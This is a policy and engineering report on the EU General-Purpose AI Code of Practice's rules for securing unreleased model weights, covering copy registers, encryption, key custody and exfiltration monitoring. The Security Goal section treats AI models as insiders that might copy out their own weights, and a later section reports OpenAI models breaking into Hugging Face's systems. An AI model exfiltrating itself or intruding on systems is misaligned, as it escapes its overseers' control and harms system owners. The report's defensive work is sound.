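# Technical controls for unreleased model weights under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

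## Which model weights the Code protects and how its rules bind

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, translate and do many other tasks. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as a way for these companies to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. It has three chapters, and the one on safety and security concerns only the most capable models. An appendix to that chapter sets out ten points on protecting these models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Six deal with storing, moving and running weights (Appendix 4.2), and four with the interfaces used to access them (Appendix 4.3).

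### Weights and the three states of data

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, which the Code calls "model parameters", are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them over weeks or months on large clusters of chips, and the final weights are stored in ordinary files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

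Anyone who has those files, enough suitable processors and software that matches the model's design can run the model without repeating the training. Most of the owner's safeguards do not come with the copy. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives filtering a model's inputs and outputs and restricting access to vetted users as examples of safety measures. Both operate on the provider's servers, so a stolen copy runs without them. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes the weights, so that safeguard is copied with them, but a thief can weaken or remove it with a little further training, known as a fine-tuning attack. The provider cannot recall the copy or see what its new holder does with it.

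Security engineers classify data by three states. Weights are at rest when they are stored on a disk or in a backup, in transit when they move between machines, and in use when a processor has them in memory to compute with. Encryption protects weights well in the first two states, since a thief who copies an encrypted file without its key can't use it. It helps less with weights in use, because an ordinary processor needs them unencrypted. The weights of a model that serves customers are usually in all three states at once.

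### From Article 55 to Appendix 4

The binding law is the AI Act. Article 55(1)(d), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Recital 115*, one of the Act's explanatory opening paragraphs, published on the European Commission's site, lists dangers that providers should consider, including accidental leakage, unauthorised release and theft, and names "securing model weights" as one way to address them. *Recital 114*, on the same site, says the duty applies whether the provider offers the model alone or inside a product.

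A model is classed as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider may contest the presumption, but not by pointing to its safeguards. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model still poses systemic risks when they are well mitigated.

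The Act does not define "adequate" cybersecurity. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Under Commitment 6, which covers the cybersecurity duty, providers that have signed the Code (signatories) commit to protecting their models throughout their lifecycle so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release remain acceptable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

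Two measures implement the commitment. Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to write a Security Goal, a statement of the attackers that its security must withstand. The signatory chooses the goal, but it must cover insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the latter as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million for the operation and major attack infrastructure already in place, but no existing access to the target. Insiders include AI models as well as people, because a model might try to copy out its own weights. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services. They fall within a Security Goal only as "other expected threat actors", and the provider has to judge, given what its models can do, whether to expect them.

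Measure 6.2 requires security that meets the Security Goal, "including" the controls in Appendix 4. The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, to be added to where needed. A provider whose Security Goal names stronger attackers may therefore need more than the Appendix 4 controls. Signatories may phase in the controls, adding stronger ones as a model's capabilities grow.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

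In early September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the Code, listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not listed. Fewer companies than the list suggests have weights to protect under Commitment 6, because the Safety and Security Chapter is relevant only to the few providers with models in the systemic-risk class, though others may choose to sign it.

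The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, supervises signatories more lightly, focusing on whether they follow the Code. Following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

Providers that refuse to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares their measures with the Code's. The ten points on weights are therefore likely to be a standard of comparison for Meta too, if it has a model in scope whose weights it does not release. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. On 2 August 2026, the Commission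 gained the power to fine both signatories and non-signatories up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### What "unreleased" covers

Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 apply to "unreleased model parameters", a phrase the glossary does not define. If "unreleased" had its everyday meaning of "not yet launched", the controls would stop applying when a chatbot opened to the public, even though its weights would be just as secret and as worth stealing as before.

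Commitment 6 rules that reading out because it requires Signatories to keep up their security for a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Launch alone does not end this duty, so unreleased weights are those the public cannot download, including the weights of every model that a company sells only through an app or a programming interface. Elsewhere in the chapter, Samwald and colleagues also treat offering access to a model and publishing its weights as separate steps.

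Under the same wording, the duty continues when a provider places a copy on a customer's own servers under contract, because the provider has put the model on the market but has not made the weights public. It also continues for a retired model in an archive until someone securely deletes the files. The text does not specify who must have made the weights available, so on a literal reading the provider's duty ends even if a thief posts them online. There would then be little left to keep secret, though the provider's other models might rely on the same compromised defences.

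The duty begins well before launch. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the main training run that builds its general capabilities, and everything the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model. On that view, Commitment 6 covers snapshots saved during training, as well as fine-tuned and compressed versions. The Code's glossary supports this reading, since its definition of "model" generally includes versions with few or no safety measures, which developers keep for testing and which would be especially dangerous if stolen. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

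### Models that never leave the company

It is less clear whether the Act reaches a model that only its developer uses. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that existed only inside the company. Andrš (2026) starts from that incident in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and warns that companies cannot assume the models they keep in-house are outside the Act's scope.

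The argument against coverage is based on the Act's wording. The Act's duties apply to a provider that places a model on the Union market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A model that no customer ever uses seems to fall outside both the duties and the definition.

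The Commission does not go that far. Its examples of placing on the market, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, include a model used for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Weil, another law firm, treats these cases as exceptions. Its *Are you a GPAI model provider* answers "Generally, no" to whether the Act applies to purely internal use. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by Apollo Research, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Apollo, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour, argues from recital 97 of the Act that a model counts as placed on the market once the company builds it into a working AI system, even an internal one, which describes most internal use at the leading developers. Apollo would exempt only models that a company develops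 and deploys solely for scientific research, and would not count research aimed at products. It still calls the matter an open question.

If an internal model and a commercial one come from the same large pre-training run, the Commission regards them as one model, and the internal version's weights need protection whatever the company does with them. A model that the company is preparing for sale is already in its lifecycle. The doubt is about a model with its own pre-training run that the developer never offers to anyone. If such a model writes much of the code for the company's paid products, it is arguably essential to providing them, but no court has ruled on the point. Signatories to the Code undertake to take account of models they are developing or using, as well as those they sell, but a voluntary text cannot widen the scope of the Act.

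A cautious developer will treat internal weights as covered by the Code. It has good reason to protect them anyway, since its strongest model is often unreleased.

### An objective that binds and a measure that can change

Every point in the two appendices begins with a mitigation objective that the signatory must achieve, followed by a listed measure for achieving it, marked "(a)". Measure 6.2 allows a signatory to depart from the listed measure, for instance because of how its organisation or computing infrastructure works, but only if it puts in place an alternative that achieves the same objective.

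The third point of Appendix 4.2 shows how this works. Its objective is to prevent unauthorised access to weights during transport and at rest. The listed measure is encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys stored on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component inside a computer that releases keys only if the machine started in an approved state. A provider may instead keep its keys in a hardware security module, a dedicated tamper-resistant device that serves many machines. It must then justify how the substitute achieves the objective in its Model Report, the document it gives the AI Office when it places the model on the market. A provider that stored its keys unprotected on the same disk as the weights could not justify doing so, because anyone who copied the disk could read everything on it.

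Most of the objectives in Appendix 4.2 require "prevention", while three of the four in Appendix 4.3 require only "reduction" of a risk. No control prevents every conceivable attack, and Appendix 4 exists to meet the Security Goal, so "prevention" is sensibly read as prevention against the attackers specified in that goal.

Some of the listed measures also carry qualifiers, the most important of which is "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a provider cannot set a measure aside just because it is costly or inconvenient. A provider could argue that confidential computing, for example, is not yet necessary for a particular model, but would need a reason related to risk.

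| Point | Result required | Listed measure | Qualifiers and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (1) | Accountability for all stored copies | Secure internal register of every device and location that stores weights | None |
| 4.2 (2) | No unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices, meaning those outside the security team's administration | Access management on all devices that store weights, with alerts for such copying | None |
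| 4.2 (3) | No unauthorised access in transit or at rest | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, keys on a TPM | "As appropriate" |
| 4.2 (4) | No unauthorised access during temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep data when the power goes off | No definition of "legitimate use" |
| 4.2 (5) | No unauthorised access in use | Confidential computing: running the model in a shielded part of the processor, after a check of signed evidence about its code and configuration | "As appropriate" |
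| 4.2 (6) | No unauthorised physical access | Entry to data centres and other sensitive sites for required staff only, with regular inspections | No fixed interval for inspections |
| 4.3 (1) | No unnecessary access through interfaces | Explicit authorisation of required people and software, multi-factor authentication, a check at least every six months | None |
| 4.3 (2) | Less risk of exploited flaws and data leaks | Thorough review of interface software by a security team, automated review of its code, or both | "And/or": automated review alone can suffice |
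| 4.3 (3) | Less risk of exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of weights | Hardened interfaces | Limits on output rate are only an example |
| 4.3 (4) | Less risk from insiders and hijacked accounts | A limit on how many people have non-hardened access | No figure |

Under the first point, the provider may keep as many copies of the weights as it likes if its register accounts for each stored one. The final text sets no maximum, and a large service needs many copies to answer many users at once. Under the last row, the signatory must restrict the number of people with non-hardened access. These people have a more direct route to the weights, for instance an account that can open the weight files themselves. A hardened interface permits only a narrow set of operations, such as sending the model a question and receiving its answer, and resists copying.

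## Keeping a register of every copy and blocking unapproved copying

Points (1) and (2) of Appendix 4.2, which cover the register of stored copies and copying to unmanaged devices, also come first in practice. Most of the other controls depend on the register, because a provider can't encrypt or delete a copy it doesn't know it has.

### Where copies arise

Copies start to build up as soon as training begins. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the run can resume after a fault. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work repeated after each failure. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the interval that minimizes the total time lost. If each save takes C minutes and the interval is s minutes, saving takes up 1440C/s minutes a day. If the run fails F times a day and each failure loses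 half an interval on average, repeated work takes up Fs/2 minutes a day. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives s = √(2880C/F). Ling-1T's developers chose 48 minutes, or 30 checkpoints a day. At that rate, a 90-day run would produce 2,700 checkpoints.

Developers do not keep every checkpoint they save. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, has 375 billion weights. Its developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 training steps, removed older ones over time and kept a subset for evaluation, usually one every 5,000 steps. On that schedule, the model's 450,000 steps of pre-training would produce about 1,800 checkpoints, of which 90 would remain. A scheduled job also copied completed checkpoints to Amazon S3, a cloud storage service, in case the cluster's own file system was lost.

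A training checkpoint is much larger than the finished weights because it also contains the optimiser state, the running averages needed to resume training. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives a checkpoint size of 980 GB for a model with 70 billion weights, or 14 bytes per weight. At that ratio, one checkpoint of a trillion-weight model would take up 14 TB.

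Evaluation adds copies, because the machines that test a model need its weights too. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes ByteDance's storage system, in which evaluation jobs typically download a new checkpoint soon after the training job saves it. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, produces more checkpoints, often for several competing versions. *LayerCheck* (2026) presents a method that saves only some of a model's layers at each checkpoint, so one version's weights may be spread across several files.

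Before launch, developers convert the weights to the format their serving software requires, and often compress them by storing each weight in fewer bytes. They may also merge versions. *K2-Horizon* reports averaging four late checkpoints of the largest model to start that model's next stage of training. Each of these operations creates a new file that matches no earlier one and may be just as valuable to a thief.

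A popular service then needs many servers, and each has to load the model. According to *InstantInfer* (2026), this usually happens when a request arrives for a model that the provider loads only on demand, when traffic surges, when the weights or configuration are updated, or after a crash. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that in earlier systems for starting models quickly, each server holds its own copy of the weights.

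Many providers also sell their models through cloud companies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers models from several developers on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, each developer's models run from a dedicated account that the developer cannot access. When a customer tunes a model there, AWS makes a private copy for that customer, as AWS's *Design AI responsibly with built-in safety and guardrails* explains. *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture*, a community write-up of an AWS talk, shows the base model and the tuned version in separate storage areas. Backups that include weights create further copies, which often outlast the originals.

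### Counting the copies of one model

Suppose a model has one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, so a copy takes up 1 TB. The provider runs 2,000 servers that cache the file on their own disks. It also keeps three replicas of the master file in each of three storage regions, and three replicas of each of the 40 checkpoints it has retained.

| Where the copies are | Calculation | Stored copies |
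|---|---|---|
| Local disks of the serving fleet | 2,000 × 1 | 2,000 |
| Master file in regional storage | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| Retained checkpoints | 40 × 3 | 120 |
| **Total** | | **2,129** |

At 1 TB each, these copies take up 2,129 TB. If the 40 checkpoints include the optimiser state at 14 bytes per weight, the total rises to 3,689 TB. A real count would be higher because the example leaves out evaluation downloads, fine-tuned versions and partners' copies.

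All 2,129 are stored copies, so the objective of point (1) covers them. The listed measure, however, calls for a register of devices and locations. A list of 2,000 server names would match that wording, but the provider could not account for its copies without also knowing which version each server holds.

Cloud storage services make replicas automatically and often split a file across many disks, which the customer cannot see. A model provider using such a service can record each region and the number of replicas it holds, so that three entries cover the nine master copies. This falls short on a strict reading of "all devices", and the provider would have to justify it as an alternative that still achieves accountability.

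The fleet accounts for 94% of the total and is also the easiest part for a provider to change. If the servers load the file straight into memory and keep nothing on disk, the number of stored copies drops to 129.

### Memory, adapters and early checkpoints

That drop depends on not counting a copy held only in memory as "stored", and the Code's wording is unclear on this. Point (4) of the same appendix, on "temporary storage", lists decryption into memory as its measure, which suggests that memory counts as storage, but point (5) deals separately with weights in use, which suggests that it does not.

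How long a copy lasts is a better guide to what belongs in the register. In *DataStates-LLM* (2026), each machine sets aside 80 GB of memory to hold its share of a checkpoint, then writes that share to shared storage while training continues. A register entry for each of those buffers would be out of date almost immediately. Kim and colleagues propose a memory pool shared by many servers, which would hold a copy for longer. The first server to start a model loads the weights into the pool and the others read them there, so the copy could remain for as long as the service runs. A workable rule is to register every machine and memory pool that may hold weights, without logging each load as a new copy.

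Fine-tuned versions count as the same model, so they belong in the register. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour when added to it. An adapter is of little use to a thief without the base model, but anyone with both has the complete fine-tuned version. The register should therefore list adapters, link each one to its base model, and treat *LayerCheck*'s partial files the same way.

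Commitment 6 exempts less capable models, and Samwald and colleagues specify in their glossary that this exemption applies to each model version separately. A checkpoint from the first weeks of training that is weaker than the best open model therefore appears to be exempt, even if the finished model is not. Listing every checkpoint in the register is still simpler and safer, because a provider relying on the exemption would have to test each one, and a thief who stole an exempt checkpoint could still skip part of the training.

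The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was more explicit than the final text. It applied the security measures to "all versions and copies" of unreleased weights and proposed an indicator with a target of 100%. It also required storage on dedicated devices that hosted only material of similar sensitivity. The final text includes neither the indicator nor the requirement for dedicated devices.

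### Building the register and keeping it accurate

A useful entry records the version, the device or storage area, the person responsible, the reason for the copy, the key that encrypts it and the date the copy should be deleted. People forget to fill in forms, so the software that writes a weight file should create the entry at the same time. Some systems already keep most of this information for other reasons. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a shared pool that stores models in blocks, with a central service that tracks which blocks belong to which model. Huawei built the pool to load models faster, but the service also provides much of what a register would for copies inside the pool.

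The provider computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short number derived from its contents, to recognise the file wherever it turns up. Identical files have the same fingerprint whatever their names, but changing a single byte produces a completely different one, so the same weights may not match once they are repackaged. For example, when a training run moves to a different number of processors, software such as ByteCheckpoint divides the weights among them differently, and files saved afterwards no longer match the earlier ones. Fingerprinting each block of weights separately, such as each layer's matrices, works better after repackaging if the blocks stay whole. It doesn't help with compression, which changes the numbers themselves, so the conversion software has to record each compressed version when it creates it. Encryption also hides the contents, so the provider should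 take the fingerprint before encrypting the file.

Discovery tools find copies that were not registered automatically. They scan disks and cloud accounts for files whose size or format suggests model weights, and compare the files' fingerprints with the register. The provider then reconciles the register with its storage logs, ideally every day, to find unrecorded copies and entries whose files are missing. A missing file means that someone moved or deleted the copy without recording it, and the security team should find out which.

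The register needs strong protection of its own, since it would show an intruder where every copy is. An intruder who could edit the register could also hide a new copy.

### Deleting a copy for good

A provider's duty to protect a copy ends when the copy is securely deleted, but the Code does not define secure deletion. Ordinary deletion usually removes only the file's directory entry and leaves the data in place until something overwrites it. Overwriting the file is unreliable on solid-state drives, which spread wear by writing new data to different cells. Shredding the drive works, but it is expensive if the goal is to remove one file from a server that is still in use.

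Destroying the encryption key avoids these problems. If the provider encrypts all copies of a version with a key used for nothing else, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable at once, including those on old backup tapes and broken drives. In the example, a separate key for each checkpoint would let the provider retire all three replicas of one checkpoint without affecting the other 39 checkpoints. This fails if someone has saved an unencrypted copy or kept a backup of the key, so the provider has to rule out both before it closes the entry.

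Some developers are reluctant to delete any checkpoints. *ByteCheckpoint* states that ByteDance must preserve all checkpoint files for traceability, so that staff can later reconstruct what happened in a run. Keeping only a fingerprint of each checkpoint and the training logs would serve part of that purpose, but staff could not use them to resume training or test the model.

### Detecting and blocking copies to unmanaged devices

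The objective of point (2) is prevention, and the alerts mentioned in its listed measure may come too late. A 1 TB file can be copied out in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The provider therefore needs to block unapproved copies before they start, usually through device enrolment. The security team gives each machine it manages a digital certificate, and the storage system sends weights only to machines that present a valid one. Separate permissions control which people and programs may request the weights.

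Enrolment does not stop someone from copying weights off an approved machine. To control such copying, providers label files that contain weights. Monitoring software on the machine checks for the label whenever a program copies or uploads a file, and can block the operation or raise an alert. Labels are easily lost, because a program that converts or repackages the weights may not carry the label over.

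Monitoring outbound traffic can detect a large transfer without relying on labels, even if the contents are encrypted. This works only at the edge of the network, because large transfers are routine inside it. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 504 processors whose machines together read about 230 GB per second from storage when a training session starts. At that speed, a terabyte moves in just over four seconds, so an alert on internal volume would go off constantly. Some bulk traffic at the edge is also legitimate, such as *K2-Horizon*'s uploads to Amazon S3, so the monitoring has to recognise approved destinations.

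A patient thief can stay below a daily limit on outbound data. Every Security Goal must cover outside attackers who have several months to work with. Taking 1 TB over 90 days requires only about 11 GB a day, or roughly one megabit per second, which would never trigger an alert set at 50 GB a day. The monitoring therefore has to add up traffic by source and destination over months, and set a much lower limit for machines that have no reason to send much data out.

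If an alert points to a theft, the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires the provider to send a first report to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. The provider must report even if the theft is only reasonably likely and not yet confirmed.

### How copies escape the register

Forgotten checkpoints are probably the most common failure, because they arise from normal work. In the cluster studied in *From Detection to Recovery*, checkpoint files were the main cause of storage growth over 55 days. Expiry dates catch forgotten checkpoints that are in the register. Unregistered ones can be detected by looking for storage growth that the registered copies don't account for.

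Interrupted training produces a less obvious kind of copy. *K2-Horizon* reports 40 rollbacks of its largest model to an earlier checkpoint during pre-training, usually after a sudden jump in training error. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, enough for 16 checkpoints. Unless the software overwrites the discarded checkpoints, they remain beside newer ones with the same step numbers. A register that identifies checkpoints by step number could not distinguish them, though their fingerprints would differ.

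A copy can also move to another device without changing its file path. ByteDance's system, for example, moves older checkpoints from solid-state drives to hard drives and keeps the original path. A register that tracks copies only by path will then have the wrong device, which matters when staff remove the old drives or inspect the new ones. Staff can find the error by checking the storage system's records of the move.

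An engineer under pressure to debug a fault may copy a checkpoint to a workstation and forget about it. If the security team manages that workstation, the copy does not trigger the alert in point (2), which covers only unmanaged devices. Reconciling the storage log with the register reveals the copy, because the log shows a complete read of the file and the register has no new entry.

Splitting a file can defeat a fingerprint, even though renaming it does not. Splitting is also routine. ByteCheckpoint, for example, cuts large files into fixed-size pieces to upload them faster and joins them afterwards, so a thief's fragments might look like ordinary traffic. The storage log is better evidence. If an account has read every part of a model over several weeks, with no training or serving job to explain it, that activity deserves investigation regardless of the file names.

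The provider has least visibility into partners' caches. It cannot access their accounts to scan them, so it relies on inventories and audit rights secured by contract, and on logs of key use if it controls the keys. Customers' tuned copies are even harder to control. AWS lets customers encrypt custom and copied models with keys they manage themselves, and the model's developer cannot retire such a copy by destroying its own key. The provider's security team does not administer partners' servers, so on a literal reading every approved deployment to a partner is a copy to an unmanaged device and should trigger an alert. This is tolerable if the alert confirms that an approved transfer reached its intended destination.

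### Whether the Code should have capped copies

Neither the second draft nor the final Code set a limit on the number of copies. The main reason for a limit is that a thief needs only one copy. If each copy had an independent 0.01% risk of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be about 19% with 2,129 copies and 1.3% with 129. RAND, an American research organisation, also advises developers to centralise copies. A numerical limit would also be easy to check and would force providers to delete old checkpoints.

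Recent engineering work weakens the claim that serving many users requires a stored copy on every server. In Huawei's tests, caching models in each machine's own memory did not speed up a cold start, the launch of a model that is not yet running, because every machine still had to fetch the full model. A shared pool cut the wait to about 320 seconds. Kim and colleagues' shared pool cut start times from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. Loading the weights had taken only 5–11% of the original start time, so most of the gain came from something other than faster loading. They tested only two servers, an emulated pool and models of up to 14 billion weights, but sharing one copy did not slow the servers down.

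The first argument against a cap is that the calculation assumes each server's risk is independent. Two thousand identical servers run the same software, and a flaw that lets an attacker into one probably lets them into all, so removing half of the servers would barely reduce the risk. A shared pool has a similar problem, because every server that uses it has a route to the same copy. Setting the cap too low would also make users wait longer. *InstantInfer* found that when a request has to wait for a model to start, the start accounts for at least 99.6% of the delay, and starts are most frequent during traffic bursts and after crashes.

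A single limit on the number of copies would also treat an encrypted backup in a vault the same as a file on an engineer's workstation. Providers might respond by cutting backups first, or by keeping more copies in memory, where they might not count. The limit would have to vary with the model's size and number of users, and the Code would need constant revision. Industry was already objecting to less demanding rules. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a comment filed in the German parliament's lobby register, called the draft's rules on stored weights overly prescriptive and asked for measures based on risk and outcomes.

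On balance, the Code was right to leave out a general cap on copies, mainly because the number of serving copies is a poor measure of how exposed they are. The case for a limit is stronger for copies that serve no users, such as old checkpoints, evaluation downloads and debugging copies. There are fewer of them, they often receive less attention, and deleting them doesn't slow the service. The Code could have required each provider to set its own maximum for these copies and explain any excess. A provider with an accurate register can do this anyway, for instance by keeping at most 40 checkpoints unless a named manager approves more.

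## Encrypting stored and moving weights and guarding the keys

Once a provider knows where its copies of the weights are, it has to make them useless to anyone who takes one. Points (3) and (4) of Appendix 4.2 call for encryption in storage and in transit, and for decryption only into memory and only for legitimate use. With encryption, the secret to guard is a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte file. But thousands of servers need that key, and a thief who gets it and any encrypted copy has the model.

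### "Always encrypted" and "as appropriate"

The measure listed in point (3) is to ensure that weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate". "As appropriate" makes more sense as referring to the method of encryption, because "always" would mean nothing if a provider could leave low-risk copies unencrypted. On this reading, the provider encrypts every copy and chooses how, subject to the minimum given after "including", which is 256-bit security with keys on a TPM.

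The chapter's recitals support this stricter reading. In them, Samwald and colleagues call for an interpretation that serves to mitigate systemic risk. They expect that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced technique can conclusively rule out the risk. Encrypting files is routine and takes little computing time because server processors have built-in instructions for it, so a provider would struggle to show that leaving a checkpoint unencrypted was appropriate.

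The qualifier matters more inside a cluster. Developers spread large models over many chips, and in some training setups the chips constantly fetch pieces of the weights from one another. Encrypting every exchange could slow training considerably. The Code doesn't define "transportation", but it is more natural to treat this traffic as part of using the weights, under point (5), and to reserve point (3) for weights moving between storage, servers and sites.

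### Envelope encryption step by step

A TPM is far too slow to encrypt a terabyte, so it can protect only keys. Providers therefore use two layers of keys, an arrangement known as envelope encryption:

1. The program that saves the weights generates a random 256-bit data key.
2. It encrypts the file with that key using AES-256, the standard cipher for bulk data, in a mode that also reveals tampering. The most common such mode, GCM, can process at most about 69 GB in one operation, so a 1 TB file needs at least 15 separately encrypted pieces. Much smaller pieces are more practical, because servers can load them in parallel.
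3. A TPM or a hardware security module (HSM) encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, which stays inside the device.
4. The program stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted file and erases the plain data key from memory.
5. A server that needs the model sends the wrapped key to the device. If the server is in an approved state, the device unwraps the data key and releases it.
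6. The server decrypts the pieces straight into memory.

A thief who copies the file and the wrapped key together still can't read the weights without the wrapping key.

The "approved state" in step 5 refers to the software with which the machine started. At each stage of start-up, the running component computes a hash H (a cryptographic fingerprint) of the next component and passes it to the TPM, which updates an internal register:

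new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the component)

The symbol ‖ means that the TPM joins the two values before hashing them. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every component and on their order. When the provider locks a key to the TPM, it records the register value from an approved start-up, and the TPM releases the key only if the current value matches. An HSM can't observe how a server started, so it needs signed evidence of the register values from the server's TPM (attestation). Either way, the values describe the machine only as it was at start-up, so an intruder who takes over a server later can still read whatever that server has decrypted.

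With two layers of keys, a provider can replace the wrapping keys without re-encrypting the weights. In the earlier example of one master file and 40 retained checkpoints, it would re-encrypt 41 short data keys and distribute the results, rather than re-encrypt 2,129 TB of weights. If a data key itself has leaked, however, the provider has to re-encrypt the file with a new one.

Under this arrangement, a provider that wants to delete a version by destroying its key has to destroy the wrapping key. A wrapped data key is stored beside every copy of the file, including copies on old backup tapes, so the provider can't be sure of destroying every wrapped data key. Destroying the wrapping key is safe only if each version has its own.

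### Why a 256-bit key may not give 256-bit security

A method has n bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2^n operations. AES-256 has a 256-bit key and about 256 bits of security, because nobody knows an attack much better than trying every key. Public-key methods let anyone encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. They have more mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit. One such method, RSA, can be broken by factoring a large number, which is much easier than trying every key. For elliptic-curve methods, the number of operations in the best known general attack is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, so the bits of security are about half the key length.

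The US standards agency NIST lists comparable strengths in its key-management guidance, Special Publication 800-57:

| Security | Symmetric cipher | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | Triple DES (obsolete) | 2,048 bits | 224–255 bits |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256–383 bits |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384–511 bits |
| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits or more |

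The curve behind X25519, a widely used method for agreeing on a key over a network, provides about 128 bits of security. These figures assume the attacker has no large quantum computer, which would break RSA and elliptic curves of every practical size.

Suppose a provider encrypts a weight file with AES-256, wraps the data key with RSA-2048 and uses X25519 for its network connections. A thief who copies the stored file and its wrapped key will attack RSA rather than AES, and can recover the data key and decrypt the file after about 2^112 operations. Breaking the connection takes about 2^128 operations. If the connection carries the encrypted file with its wrapped key, an eavesdropper who breaks it must still break RSA. If it delivers an unwrapped data key to a server, as key services commonly do, an eavesdropper who breaks it and also has the encrypted file can decrypt the file. The overall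 strength is that of the weakest algorithm, RSA-2048, so the provider has 112-bit security despite its 256-bit data key.

A machine running at 10^18 operations a second would still need about 165 million years to perform 2^112 operations. The shortfall matters because the Code specifies 256 bits, and because better attacks can quickly eliminate a security margin.

The objective is to prevent access to the weights, so the 256-bit figure has to cover every step whose failure would expose them. If it applied only to the cipher on the file, a provider could wrap the data key with 512-bit RSA, which anyone can break within hours on rented computers, and still claim 256-bit security.

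Current technology can meet the 256-bit requirement literally. The data key is already 256 bits, and the provider can wrap it with another AES-256 key inside the TPM or HSM, which avoids public-key methods. For connections, the provider can use ML-KEM-1024, the largest version of NIST's post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, and encrypt the traffic with AES-256. Post-quantum methods run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. Valsorda (2026) explains in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the US National Security Agency's rules for national security systems, CNSA 2.0, require ML-KEM-1024 because they are designed for the 256-bit level throughout.

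Common configurations of TLS, the protocol that secures most network connections, fall short. They often use X25519 alone. A newer option, X25519MLKEM768, combines X25519 with a mid-sized version of ML-KEM so that an attacker has to break both. It is therefore as strong as the stronger part, about 192 bits. Some servers also encrypt traffic with AES-128 by default.

TPMs have a similar gap. Software usually stores TPM-protected keys on disk, encrypted under a parent key that stays in the chip. The standard templates for that parent key specify RSA-2048 or a 256-bit elliptic curve, with AES-128 to encrypt the keys it protects. A 256-bit data key encrypted this way has at most 128-bit protection, so a provider can keep its keys on a TPM, as the Code requires, and still fall short of the strength set in the same sentence of the Code. Some TPMs support an AES-256 parent key, but the provider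 has to select it explicitly. The provider could also store the data key in the TPM's permanent memory, which holds only a few kilobytes.

### Where to keep the keys for thousands of servers

The Code has good reasons to name the TPM. It costs little, and most servers already have one. It ties a key to one machine, so a drive removed from the data centre is unreadable elsewhere, and the server can restart without contacting a central service.

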